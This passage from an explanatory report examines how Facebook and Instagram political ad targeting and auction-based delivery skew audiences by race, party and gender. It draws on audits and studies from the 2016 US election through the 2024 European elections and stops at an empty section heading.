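The strength of a proxy can vary from place to place. In *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) studied "ethnic affinity", a label Facebook gave users based on the content they engaged with. The labels closely matched Census figures on race, but Facebook labelled more users as African-American, relative to the population, in former slave states than elsewhere. Black and white users in those states differed more in the cultural content they engaged with, so the algorithm identified Black users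 more easily. An advertiser using the same setting in two states could therefore reach most of the group in one and miss much of it in the other.

### Proxies on Facebook

Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, measured how well Facebook's options worked as proxies. They argued that an advertiser's targeting should be judged by the audience it produces, regardless of the advertiser's intent or the options it used. Their *representation ratio* is the share of a group that the advertiser selects, divided by the share of everyone else that it selects. For the television channel, the ratio is 60%/10%, or 6. They suggested a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as a possible threshold for discrimination, based on the "80% rule" used to detect unequal treatment in hiring.

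The shares should count only people for whom the advertisement is relevant. By this standard, an advertisement for men's clothes that reaches mostly men may treat the sexes equally, while one for a well-paid job with the same audience does not. In their calculations, Speicher and colleagues assumed that every ethnic group was equally likely to find an advertisement relevant.

To apply the measure to users whose race they knew, the researchers took names from North Carolina's public voter records, uploaded lists that each contained voters of a single race, and looked up how many people on each list had a given attribute. "African American affinity", which Facebook had already barred from housing, job and financial advertisements, had a ratio of 7.06 for Black voters. But "very liberal" had a ratio of 6.44, and an interest in online games had a ratio of 4.91. "Very conservative" had a ratio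 of 0.18, so an advertiser who selected it would have left out most Black voters. For Asian voters, an interest in vegetarianism had a ratio of 2.23.

The political labels were almost as closely tied to race as the racial label was, so banning the racial label leaves advertisers with good substitutes. For the same reason, a candidate who selects very liberal users simply to save money will address a disproportionately Black audience.

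Facebook offered advertisers about 1,100 standard attributes and also let them type in their own choice of interests, of which Speicher and colleagues collected nearly 240,000. People with "African American affinity" made up 89% of the audience for BlackNews.com, compared with 16% of American users. Facebook also suggested related interests, so advertisers did not need to guess which ones would work. The researchers started from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and followed the suggestions to Fox News Channel (67%), then Sean Hannity (88%) and eventually *The Sean Hannity Show* (95%).

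Between 2022 and 2024 Facebook removed thousands of targeting options. Soon after the removals began, The Markup (2022), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, examined the remaining options. Facebook had removed "BET", for Black Entertainment Television, but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience overlapped with that of "BET" by 99%. Advertisers could no longer select "Gay pride", but they could reach more than 13 million of the same people through "RuPaul's Drag Race". Companies used such options. The genealogy service Ancestry, for example, targeted advertisements with "telenovela", "BET Hip Hop Awards" and "African culture".

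Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* that political advertisers did the same in the 2022 US midterm elections. They measured the political and racial skew of the interests that campaigns had used, without buying advertisements or having access to Facebook's internal data. In one method, similar to that of Speicher and colleagues, they uploaded lists of people of one party or race and compared how common an interest was on each list. One example was an interest in Ted Nugent, a rock musician known for his conservative politics. In the other method, they identified the Facebook pages that were popular among people with an interest, then used an existing dataset to score the political leaning of the websites connected with those pages.

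Major campaigns spent money on both including and excluding people by interests that correlated with party or race. None of these interests matched party or race perfectly, so some people from the other side always remained in the audience. Facebook also published the targeting data only as weekly totals for each advertiser, so Sapiezynski and colleagues could see that a campaign had paid to reach people with a certain interest, but not which of its messages it had aimed at them. They could not use these data to distinguish a campaign that sent every group the same advertisement from one that told each group something different.

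### Lists and lookalikes

An advertiser can target people by sex, race or age without using a proxy by uploading a list of them. Many American states publish voter records with names, addresses and dates of birth, and eight states included race when Speicher and colleagues wrote. They uploaded 10,000 randomly chosen names from North Carolina's records to Facebook for each of nine groups defined by sex, race or age. Facebook could match between 57% and 71% of each list to people it could reach with advertisements.

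The researchers then checked how many of the matched people Facebook placed in the same group. Facebook did so for 91.4% of the women and 82.5% of the Black voters, but for only 28.8% of the Asian voters. The low figure probably has more to do with Facebook's labels than with the list, since the names came from a file in which voters had stated their race. If so, an advertiser with a good list could target Asian voters more accurately than Facebook's menu allowed. Removing options from the menu does not affect such an advertiser, who gives the platform names and never mentions race.

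Lookalike audiences can extend a list of a few thousand people to millions. The advertiser chooses a country and a size, from 1% to 10% of the country's population, according to *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). Facebook ranks people by their similarity to those on the list and selects the closest. Speicher and colleagues built lookalikes from their North Carolina lists in five bands, each containing about 4.2 million Americans. "African American affinity" was 5.5 times as common on the list of Black voters as among American users generally. It was 5.2 times as common in the closest band and 5.1 times in the next. The skew was weaker in more distant bands, but all but one of the lookalike audiences built from lists of a single ethnic group exceeded the threshold of 1.25.

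The lookalike audience was more politically distinctive than the list. Engagement with liberal content was three times as common among the listed Black voters as among American users, but more than four times as common in the closest lookalike band. The researchers had chosen the list by race alone. The people on it also tended to be liberal, and Facebook's algorithm apparently gave this enough weight to select an even more liberal audience. A charity or shop could therefore separate people by politics without meaning to.

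Withholding sensitive features from the algorithm does not prevent demographic bias. For housing, job and credit advertisements, Facebook introduced Special Ad Audiences, a kind of lookalike audience that was not supposed to use features such as age and gender. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* showed that these audiences could still reproduce the demographic bias of the original list, because other features carried much the same information. A 2021 audit, *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, again found racial bias in both Special Ad Audiences and ordinary lookalike audiences. One lookalike audience built from a list of Asian people was 100% Asian.

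Advertisers could narrow an audience still further by combining options. Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) showed in *Facebook's Advertising Platform* that a campaign could reach a single chosen person or household. At the time, Facebook required a list of at least 20 people, compared with 300 at LinkedIn, 500 at Twitter and 1,000 at Google. Campaigns can run many advertisements with small audiences, although one seen by a single household cannot shift opinion across a country.

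### The Internet Research Agency's advertisements

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, made the best-documented attempt to divide people through targeted advertising. In May 2018, Democrats on a congressional intelligence committee published 3,517 of its Facebook advertisements from 2015 to 2017, with their targeting settings. In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) selected the advertisements that had cost the most or drawn the most views or clicks. They showed the 485 of these that ran before the 2016 election to 2,886 Americans in three surveys. One survey asked whether people would report an advertisement to the platform, another whether they approved of it, and the third whether they saw false claims in it.

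The researchers measured divisiveness by dividing the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers by the largest gap the scale allowed. Divisiveness averaged 0.34 for approval, equivalent to a gap of 1.4 points on a scale from −2 to +2. It averaged 0.24 for reporting and 0.17 for false claims. About a fifth of the advertisements scored above 0.5. Liberals tended to approve of those that condemned police violence or defended Muslims, while conservatives tended to approve of those that celebrated Confederate heritage or demanded tighter borders.

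These averages probably exaggerate the disagreement. Only about 15 people rated each advertisement on each question, perhaps six of them liberals and six conservatives. Two groups that small will rarely have exactly the same average, even if liberals and conservatives as a whole agree. If individual approval scores typically varied by 1.5 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.17, half the gap the researchers found. The advertisements were still divisive on average, but the figure for any single advertisement is unreliable.

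Ribeiro and colleagues then re-entered the agency's settings into Facebook's advertising system, without running the advertisements, to find out who would have been eligible to see them. Compared with American Facebook users as a whole, African Americans were over-represented in about 70% of the eligible audiences and liberals in 82%. The agency had mostly chosen interests and had hardly used lists. "African-American history" and the civil rights movement were among the most common interests.

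The agency's settings favoured people who were likely to agree with the message. Liberals in the survey approved more of an advertisement when liberals made up a larger share of its eligible audience (a correlation of 0.41), and the same pattern held for conservatives (0.32). Both groups were also slightly less likely to want to report the advertisements aimed at them (−0.17 and −0.15). Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that targeting had helped the agency avoid people who might have raised the alarm. They also found that a typical advertisement drew clicks on 10.8% of views, compared with a Facebook average of 0.9%. This is good evidence that the agency found interested people, but it does not show that anyone's opinion changed.

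Facebook's suggestions may have helped the agency build these audiences. About 64% of the advertisements targeted at least three interests that Facebook would have suggested based on others in the same advertisement. One advertisement aimed at people interested in Islam used 13 interests, each of which Facebook suggested in response to at least one of the others. This overlap does not prove that the staff relied on the suggestions. They could have thought of some of the interests themselves, since anyone who wants to reach Muslims might type in both "Islam" and "Ramadan".

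### Whom a campaign gains by targeting

Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, argue mathematically that a campaign can do better by advertising to its opponent's supporters than to people who are likely to agree with it.

In their model an advertisement does not argue for either side. It makes people think about an issue, and they learn from their own reaction which candidate suits them. Each voter has an ideal policy between 0 and 1, but does not know exactly where it lies. Candidate A offers policy 0 and candidate B offers policy 1. A voter whose best estimate is x prefers A by 1 − 2x, or B if this is negative. Voting also takes time and trouble, so people vote only if their preference is stronger than their personal cost of voting. If F(z) is the share of people whose cost is below z, A's expected lead from a voter with estimate x is

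v(x) = F(1 − 2x) − F(2x − 1)

Lucy's estimate is 0.2, so she prefers A by 0.6. In Eldar and Hidir's example, where most people's costs of voting are near 0.5, there is a 73% chance that she will vote, and if she does, she will certainly vote for A. If A shows her an advertisement, there is an 80% chance that her reaction confirms her leaning, which moves her estimate to 0.18 and raises her chance of voting to about 80%. There is a 20% chance that it makes her doubt, which moves her estimate to 0.27 and lowers her chance of voting to about 40%. Her average chance of voting is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, so A loses one percentage point by advertising to its own supporter.

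Ryan is Lucy's mirror image, with an estimate of 0.8 and a 73% chance of voting for B. The same advertisement lowers that chance by one point, so A should show it to him but not to Lucy. The advertisement changes only turnout, not either voter's average estimate. Lucy's two possible estimates, for example, still average 0.2.

In general, a campaign gains from making people think if the votes it wins from favourable reactions outweigh those it loses from unfavourable ones. This depends on how the costs of voting are distributed:

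- If low costs are more common than high ones, campaigns gain only by targeting their opponent's supporters. Many of these people will vote anyway, and some will stay at home once they have doubts.
- If high costs are more common, campaigns gain only by targeting their own supporters, many of whom need stronger feelings to make voting worth the trouble.
- If middling costs are the most common, a campaign's first advertisement should go to its own mild supporters and its opponent's strong ones.
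- If voting is compulsory, the best targets are the opponent's supporters who are closest to the middle.

Eldar and Hidir cite an estimate by the political scientist André Blais and others in which low voting costs are the most common. Given that estimate, their model favours discouraging the other side's voters. They add that the model does not directly predict what happens in real elections, which many other forces also affect.

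One such force is persuasion. Suppose A slants the advertisement so that Lucy's chance of a favourable reaction rises from 80% to 85%, and she doesn't allow for the slant when interpreting her reaction. Her average chance of voting becomes 74%, and A gains a percentage point by advertising to her. If the slant worked equally well on Ryan, his chance of voting for B would fall to 70%, and he would still be the better target. But supporters of B may distrust an advertisement from A. The better choice then depends on how well the slant works on each of them, which the model leaves out. Lucy might also donate money or volunteer, which Ryan almost certainly won't do.

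Political campaigns mostly target voters who already lean their way. A Cato Institute research brief reports that in 2020, Democratic advertisements on Facebook went mainly to Democrats and Republican ones to Republicans. This pattern reflects how Facebook delivered the ads as well as the settings the campaigns chose. *Patterns in Social Media Ad Targeting in the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Bruns, 2025), which contains notes from a conference talk by the political scientist Mona Krewel, records that parties tend to target voters they assume to be ideologically close. Bruns adds that knowledge of how they do so is limited and comes largely from what campaigns say about themselves.

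Whether parties advertise to their own supporters or to their opponent's matters for the claim that targeting divides opinion, but measures of separation do not capture this difference. If each party advertises only to its own supporters, the two groups see completely different advertisements, and the dissimilarity index is 1. The index is also 1 if each party advertises only to its opponent's supporters, even though Democrats would then see only Republican advertisements instead of only Democratic ones.

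### Targeting in the 2026 midterms

Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Parties Target?*, examined 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 113 national elections in 95 countries between 2020 and 2022. They described digital targeting as nearly universal in campaigns, though how parties used it varied with each country's institutions, laws and politics.

The most detailed public information for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 comes from Meta's ad library, which reports how advertisers divided their spending among targeting options. Meta gives these figures only as totals for the last 7, 30 or 90 days, as Votta (2024) explains in the methodology of a study of 14,499 advertisers in the 2024 election. *Midterms*, an online atlas of political advertising, uses the same kind of data to compare Democratic and Republican advertisers. It shows the share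 of each party's Meta budget associated with an interest, age, custom audience or lookalike audience, and whether advertisers used an attribute to include or exclude people.

The shares of spending can add up to more than 100%, because one advertisement can use several targeting options. Suppose a campaign spends $100,000, with 70% going to advertisements that used a custom audience and 60% to advertisements that used an interest. These shares total 130%, so between $30,000 and $60,000 went to advertisements that used both.

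Meta does not disclose who is on an advertiser's list. A Republican campaign that spends 70% of its budget on custom audiences may be reaching loyal Republicans, or it may be trying to discourage Democrats, as Eldar and Hidir's model implies it should. The atlas also does not show which targeting options were used for a particular advertisement. Researchers can use it to compare what the parties paid for, but not to establish that Democratic and Republican voters saw different messages.

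Campaigns used some of the new technology in 2026 before they chose their ad targeting settings. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to track opinion trends on social media. Democratic strategists had been much slower to adopt it. Simulated voters let a campaign quickly test many messages on many groups, which gives it more reason to send different messages to different people. The campaign still needs lists, interest targeting or lookalike audiences to reach those people.

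AI chat services could add a new source of features, since people may tell a chatbot far more about their debts, illnesses or doubts than they reveal by liking a page. OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, and AdExchanger reported that the company described itself as clearly in the advertising business at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026. After the midterms, Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, predicted that data AI companies gathered during the campaign would help target future advertisements at very specific audiences. This prediction concerns later elections and does not show that campaigns used people's chats to choose audiences in 2026. Such evidence could take time to appear. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security, recalls that the public learned of the Trump campaign's work with Cambridge Analytica only after the 2016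 election, and suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

Sapiezynski and colleagues describe a shift from hand-picked interests to lookalike audiences and Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising tools. With an Advantage+ audience, an advertiser can still suggest ages and interests, but Meta's system may look beyond them for people who are likely to respond. Apple's privacy rules pushed Facebook in the same direction by reducing the data that advertisers could collect and pass on.

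With these tools, a campaign's staff may never choose a proxy. They can set the audience to all adults in Ohio and let the system learn from the first responses that people who like country music click more often. A researcher who saw only these settings would calculate a representation ratio of 1 for every group.

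## How the platform's delivery system separates audiences further

A campaign that targets all adults in Ohio favors no group in its settings, but it can rarely afford to reach everyone. An automated auction determines who sees the advertisement, and this can separate Democrats from Republicans, or men from women, even if the campaign didn't request it.

### How the auction works

On Facebook and Instagram, many of the advertisements that a user is eligible to see drop out before the auction starts. According to Jensen (2026), in *Who decides which political ads you see online?*, a Meta system called Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of possible advertisements and variations to a few thousand likely matches. The platform then scores the remaining ones. In simplified form,

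score = (bid × predicted chance of a response) + quality

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a response such as a click, and the platform often sets it for the advertiser to fit the budget. The platform estimates the predicted chance of a response for each user. The quality term depends partly on how often people hide the advertisement. The advertisement with the highest score gets the space. According to Facebook's documentation, which Ali and colleagues quote, an advertisement relevant to a person could "win an auction against ads with higher bids".

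Suppose parties A and B each bid €2 per click and have equal quality scores. The platform predicts that an average left-leaning user has a 1.1% chance of clicking on A's advertisement and a 1.0% chance of clicking on B's. For an average right-leaning user, the figures are reversed. Leaving out quality, A scores 2 × 0.011 = 0.022 for the left-leaning user and B scores 2 × 0.010 = 0.020, so A wins. If every user matched their group's average, left-leaning users would see only A's advertisement and right-leaning users only B's. The dissimilarity index would be 1, although the predictions differ by one click in a thousand views.

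Real users vary, which makes the separation less complete. Suppose A's lead in predicted clicks among left-leaning users follows a normal distribution, with an average of 0.1 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and B has the same lead among right-leaning users. A then wins 84% of the auctions for left-leaning users and 16% of those for right-leaning users, so the index is 0.68. Nearly all of this separation comes from the rule that the highest score takes the whole space. If the platform instead divided the space in proportion to its predictions, A would get 52% of the views among left-leaning users and 48% among right-leaning users, and the index would be 0.05.

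The rule also makes right-leaning users more expensive for A to reach. A would have to bid more than €2.20 per click to win the average right-leaning user, so a fixed budget reaches fewer right-leaning users than left-leaning ones. The gap can grow during a campaign, because the platform updates its predictions as people respond. If A's first clicks come mainly from left-leaning users, A's predicted response among similar users goes up, and A wins more of them.

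Platforms have a commercial reason to accept skewed audiences. *Into the Unknown* (2026), an audit of a real campaign for small-business owners, points out that when groups respond at different rates, a skewed audience performs better than a balanced one, even if the platform's predictions are perfectly accurate.

### How to run a paired audit

Outsiders can't see the bids or the predictions, but they can buy advertisements and watch where they go. In a paired audit, the researcher does the following:

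1. Choose one eligible audience with a known make-up, such as equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.
2. Prepare two advertisements with different content and a neutral one, such as a call to vote.
3. Run all three at the same time, from the same account, with the same budget and objective.
4. Compare the people who saw each advertisement.
5. Repeat with fresh audiences and new copies of the advertisements.

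Because all the advertisements target the same audience, the advertiser's targeting can't explain a difference in who sees them. They also run at the same time, so they face the same competitors and the same people are online. The neutral advertisement is a baseline. If it reaches more Democrats than Republicans, Democrats may have been easier to reach that week.

The fourth step is difficult for political audits, because Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of viewers but not their politics. Ali and colleagues instead inferred viewers' party from their location, using North Carolina's public voter records. They uploaded a list of 70,000 registered Democrats from around Greensboro and Charlotte and a list of Republicans from other parts of the state, including Raleigh. They could then count a view in Charlotte as a Democrat's and a view in Raleigh as a Republican's. In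 a second audience they swapped the regions, so that regional differences would largely cancel out. They also trimmed the lists until Facebook estimated that it could reach equal numbers from each party per day.

To check whether two advertisements reached different shares of Democrats, they calculated

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the Democratic shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the Democratic share of both audiences combined. They required a Z of more than 2.576, a level that chance alone would pass, in one direction or the other, in 1% of comparisons. If each advertisement reached 5,000 people, of whom 52% and 50% were Democrats, Z would be 2.0, which is too low.

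This formula treats each viewer as a separate random draw. On a platform that learns from early responses, a few chance clicks in the first hour might skew the rest of the run. Running several copies of an advertisement therefore gives better evidence than one large run. Ali and colleagues ran four copies of each advertisement in this part of their study.

### Advertisements for Sanders and Trump

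The researchers ran their political experiment in 2019 with advertisements for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Each had spent more on Facebook advertising than any other major candidate in his party. Most of the advertisements closely copied the campaigns' own.

| Advertisement | Democrats among the registered voters reached | Conservatives reached on the first day | Price per 1,000 views among conservatives |
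|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 69% | 4,772 | $15.39 |
| Neutral | 47% | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Trump | 39% | 7,588 | $10.98 |

In the North Carolina audiences, shown in the first column of figures, the Democratic share was 22 points higher for the Sanders advertisement than for the neutral one, and eight points lower for the Trump advertisement. If the Sanders and Trump advertisements had reached equal numbers of people, with no overlap, the dissimilarity index between Democratic and Republican viewers would be about 0.30, compared with zero from the settings alone.

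In this part of the experiment the researchers chose the "Traffic" objective, which favours people likely to click. A campaign that wants to reach both sides would be more likely to choose "Reach", so the researchers used it in the rest of their tests. They bought separate advertisements for liberal and conservative audiences in Michigan and Wisconsin, using Facebook's own political labels. Each advertisement had a budget of $100 a day for a week, and Facebook could show it to each person only once. Because each audience had its own budget, Facebook couldn't move money from one side to the other.

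The campaigns still got different results, as the last two columns show. On the first day, Sanders's advertisement reached 28% fewer conservatives than the neutral one, and Trump's reached 15% more. The neutral advertisement reached almost equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so the gap doesn't mean that conservatives were rarely online.

After seven days, Trump's ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and Sanders's had reached 17,964, or 18% fewer. (The published paper describes the shortfall as over 20%.) A campaign willing to pay more could therefore reach most of the people its opponent reached. Reaching the first 1,000 liberals with Sanders's ad cost about $5, and the first 1,000 conservatives about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, another 1,000 liberals cost about $15 and another 1,000 conservatives about $37. Prices rose apparently because Facebook first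 showed the ad to the people who were cheapest to reach.

Because of these rising costs, the first-day prices in the table understate the difference between the two campaigns. By the end of that day, Trump's advertisement was already reaching more expensive conservatives than Sanders's was. When Ali and colleagues compared the campaigns at the same number of people reached, the candidate advertising to the other side's supporters paid between two and three and a half times as much. Such prices make it harder to follow Eldar and Hidir's advice to advertise to the opponent's supporters.

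#### The disguised landing page

The auction may produce this pattern because Facebook classifies an advertisement as left-wing or right-wing before anyone sees it, or because it only reacts to what users do. To find out which, the researchers made three identical-looking advertisements showing an American flag and a call to register to vote. Each linked to a different page on the researchers' own website. When Facebook's automated crawler opened the links, the website sent it the code of Sanders's campaign page, Trump's campaign page or a neutral voting page. Anyone else who clicked went to official information about registering.

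The advertisement with Sanders's hidden code still reached a more liberal audience than the one with Trump's. In the 2019 version of the paper, Sanders's advertisement cost 1.5 times as much as Trump's to reach the same number of conservatives, and Trump's cost 1.2 times as much as Sanders's to reach the same number of liberals. In the 2021 version, which compares the cost of reaching the first 1,000 people and leaves out the neutral page, both ratios are 1.4. The exact size of the skew is uncertain because the researchers ran this test for only two days, on a few thousand people around Oxford, North Carolina. But users saw identical advertisements, so differences in their reactions can't explain a consistent skew.

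The experiment shows that this classification is enough to cause a skew. Ali and colleagues go further, concluding that it is the main source of the skew and that users' reactions only add to it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The penalty was larger for the advertisements that openly promoted a candidate, so reactions could also have a substantial effect. The researchers also found that the week-long advertisements with a higher share of positive reactions were much cheaper (a correlation of −0.91).

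#### Donors and other limits

The skew disappeared when the researchers targeted donors to Trump, Sanders or, in some cases, other Democrats. This is surprising because donors have stronger political ties than most registered voters. Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about these donors to judge what was relevant to them. Their explanation fits the later tests, in which the skew returned among people Facebook had already labelled as liberal or conservative. But the researchers had enough donors for only two audiences instead of four, so they could also have missed a small skew.

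Ali and colleagues spent about $13,700 in total on advertisements for two candidates on one platform, and they say they can't draw conclusions about how Facebook delivers real campaigns' advertisements. They repeated parts of the experiment from a second account and with budgets between $10 and $100, and got similar results. They also cite research showing that 82% of political advertisements on Facebook cost less than $100, although that figure is a share of advertisements, not of spending.

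Audience size is a more serious obstacle to generalising. The skew tended to be weaker in audiences of more than 10,000 daily users, and presidential campaigns address millions. Perhaps a large audience contains enough receptive people on both sides to use up the budget. In that case, Sanders's advertisement might reach as many conservatives as liberals, but only conservatives who already half agreed with him. A count of party members would then show no skew, even though Facebook had selected the more receptive people within each party.

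### Skew from other advertisers' bids

Competition from other advertisers can also skew an advertisement's audience, even when its content appeals equally to everyone. Suppose a careers website bids 20 cents for a click from any adult, and men and women are equally likely to click. A shoe shop bids 30 cents for women only, and its budget is large enough to win half of the auctions for them. If nobody else bids, the website wins every auction for a man and half of those for women. Women are half of the website's eligible audience but only a third of its viewers, so the audience skew is −17 percentage points.

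In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to run the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries. They aimed it at men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw the advertisement 45% more often than women.

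The researchers ruled out two possible reasons. Women clicked on 0.167% of views and men on 0.131%, so the algorithm could not have learned from a lower click rate to show women the ad less often. There was also no shortage of women to reach. In the United States, for example, Facebook offered advertisers 33 million women and 26 million men with an interest in science or engineering.

Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice. They found no significant relation between the gap and women's education, women's share of the workforce or an index of equality. The test was weak because many countries lacked data, and the researchers counted those countries as having low scores. The equality index covered only 42 countries.

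The remaining explanation was that women cost more to reach. Facebook's recommended bids for each age group and gender were higher on average for women than for men, especially at the ages where the careers advertisement had missed the most women. Data from an online retailer suggested that shops would pay more because women who clicked on advertisements were more likely than men to buy something. The careers website had started with a maximum bid of $0.20 in every country, while the average recommended bid was $0.45, so it was poorly placed to compete for more expensive viewers.

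This did not show in the website's bills. It paid an average of $0.12086 per click from men and $0.12087 per click from women. An advertiser pays only in the auctions it wins, and the website set the same bid limit for everyone. It lost the auctions for women who were more expensive to reach, so their higher prices never appeared in its accounts. An advertiser can't rule out this kind of skew by checking that it paid the same for both groups.

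Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns on three other platforms, and the ads got more views from men on all three. But they couldn't observe individual auctions, so they had to infer the competition among advertisers from recommended bids, and they had no neutral advertisement for comparison.

Political parties also compete with shops for advertising space, so a party that bids the same amount for everyone may reach too few young women if shops bid more for them. A paired audit leaves out most of this effect because the same shops bid against both advertisements. It is therefore a good way to measure the influence of content, but the total skew of a real campaign also includes the influence of other advertisers.

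### The same advertisement from different parties

Researchers can also reverse the paired audit by keeping the content the same and changing the advertiser. In *The Cost of Reach*, a preregistered study of the 2022 Dutch municipal elections, three parties used their official accounts to run 135 identical advertisements aimed at nine audiences. One party paid 9% to 11% less than the others to reach 1,000 people. Prices did not always match the researchers' expectation that parties would pay less to reach audiences that suited them. Women, people with less education and people aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach, as the science-careers study would suggest for young women.

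Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, extended this design to 30 parties in eight countries during the 2024 European elections. The parties ran 630 copies of an advertisement encouraging people to vote, each with a budget of €1 a day. Prices differed between parties in the same country by 4% on average and 27% at most. Parties tended to pay slightly less when the age and gender of the people reached matched those of their voters, but this link was weak and not always statistically significant.

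These differences are small compared with the penalties Sanders and Trump faced. On this evidence, the platform's choice depends more on what an advertisement says than on which party pays for it. But the comparison is rough, because the European researchers did not test whether a left-wing party pays more to reach right-wing voters. They selected people by education or interest in politics, or did not target them at all, and their advertisement gave right-wing voters little reason to dislike it.

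When parties run their own advertisements, the content, the audience and the advertiser all differ at once. Jensen mentions an analysis of ten Indian elections, which found that Facebook charged the governing Bharatiya Janata Party less than its rivals in nine of them. The party might have had more popular advertisements or chosen cheaper audiences, so the prices alone do not show that Facebook favoured it.

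### Germany in 2021

Unlike the audits, large studies of real campaigns cover advertisements that parties paid to show to millions of people, but the researchers don't have the control that they have in an audit. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, examined 81,549 advertisements from the 2021 German federal election. The parties spent €9.8 million on them, and people saw them more than 1.1 billion times.

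The researchers compared the ages and genders in each party's settings with those of the people who saw its advertisements. Every party except the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) reached a younger audience than it had targeted. The AfD reached about 13% more men than its settings implied, and the Greens reached 5% more women. Both differences matched the gender skew of the party's existing voters.

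Some of this difference comes from the parties' own targeting rather than from delivery. Parties used further targeting options, such as interests, employers and custom audiences, in 72% of the advertisements. If the AfD left gender open but uploaded a list of its mostly male supporters, the comparison would wrongly attribute the extra men to the algorithm. Bär and colleagues could check only age and gender, because Meta doesn't report other characteristics of the people reached.

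The researchers also compared how many views each party got per euro. The average advertisement got 127, while the Greens got 36, the business-friendly Free Democrats (FDP) 182 and the AfD 203. To find out whether the parties' choices explained these gaps, the researchers trained a model to predict views per euro from an advertisement's settings, timing and tone. The AfD received just 2.8 more views per euro than the model predicted, and the FDP 12.8 more.

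The party's name was one of the model's inputs, so the model could learn that AfD advertisements were cheap to deliver and build this into its prediction. The 2.8 therefore shouldn't be read as the AfD's remaining advantage, because if Facebook had consistently favoured the party, most of that effect would have disappeared from the result. A better test would train the model without the party's name, or only on other parties' advertisements, and then apply it to the AfD's.

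The model explained 40% of the variation in views per euro. Bär and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the public data are too incomplete to judge the algorithm. The other 60% includes things besides the algorithm that the researchers couldn't observe, such as how attractive a picture was or how much shops were bidding that day, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's influence.

### The European elections of 2024

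In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 advertisements by parties and candidates in 25 countries before the European elections of June 2024. They tested whether populist parties reached more men, using only advertisements that were not targeted by gender. Men accounted for 54.1% of views overall. In 16 of the 22 countries with populist advertisements, populist parties' audiences were more male than those of other parties.

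The researchers used a regression to compare populist advertisements with others that were alike in country, age groups targeted, tone of the text, pictures, timing and number of competing political advertisements. On average, the "excess male share" (the male share of views minus the female share) was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist advertisements.

This figure is the excess male share, which is the male share of an advertisement's audience minus the female share, although the paper's abstract calls it a 6-point higher male share. If an audience changes from 50% men to 53.1%, the male share rises by only 3.1 points, but the excess male share rises by 6.2 points because the female share falls to 46.9%. The paper's results for far-right parties show the same two-to-one ratio. Compared with centrist parties, their excess male share was 7.0 points higher and their male share was 3.5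 points higher. For far-left parties, the excess male share was 7.4 points lower than for centrist parties.

The size of the difference is also less certain than the main result suggests, though its direction is fairly secure. The main result has a standard error of 0.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 6.6, but several variants of the model in the appendix have standard errors of about 2 points. The larger errors are more plausible because a party's advertisements resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. They would widen the interval to about 2.3 to 10.1, or from 1 to 5 points of male share. A different method, which matched populist advertisements with similar ones from other parties, gave a difference of 4.6 points, or 2.3 points of male share.

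### Whether regression controls can isolate the algorithm

Bär and colleagues had data on age and gender targeting, but not on the parties' use of interests, locations or jobs. Jensen's statement that the European result remained "even after researchers accounted for advertisers' targeting choices" is therefore too broad. A party can reach mostly men without selecting a gender by targeting a proxy such as an interest in motor racing. If only one in eight populist advertisements had an audience that was 75% male because of such targeting, and the rest reached men and women equally, the average male share would be 53.1%. That would match the whole estimated difference without any skew in delivery.

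Controls can also remove part of the effect researchers are looking for. In the disguised-page test, Facebook used content to decide who should see an advertisement. If it recognises a certain kind of picture and shows it mainly to men, delivery has caused the skew, but a regression that compares only advertisements with similar pictures leaves that skew out. When Bär and colleagues added pictures and videos to a model that already included age targeting, the populist coefficient fell from 8.5 to 6.2 points. Some of that fall might be due to delivery, and some to differences in what the parties chose to show.

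The coefficient could therefore be too high because of missing targeting data or too low because of the controls for content. Adding more advertisements to the data would make the estimate more precise but would solve neither problem. Bär and colleagues accept that their data don't allow causal claims about the algorithm, although elsewhere they describe the skew as a feature of algorithmic delivery.

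Researchers could test this better by copying a random sample of populist and centrist advertisements and running them from one new account, at the same time and with the same target audience. Any consistent difference in who saw the advertisements would come from how the platform treated the content and how people reacted to it. The researchers would still need to allow for the parties' reputations and past spending, which a new account doesn't have.

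They could no longer do this in the European Union, because Meta and Google have ended political advertising there. The companies were responding to EU rules that, since October 2025, have required political advertisements to disclose their sponsor, cost and any targeting techniques.

### Choosing the right baseline in recent audits

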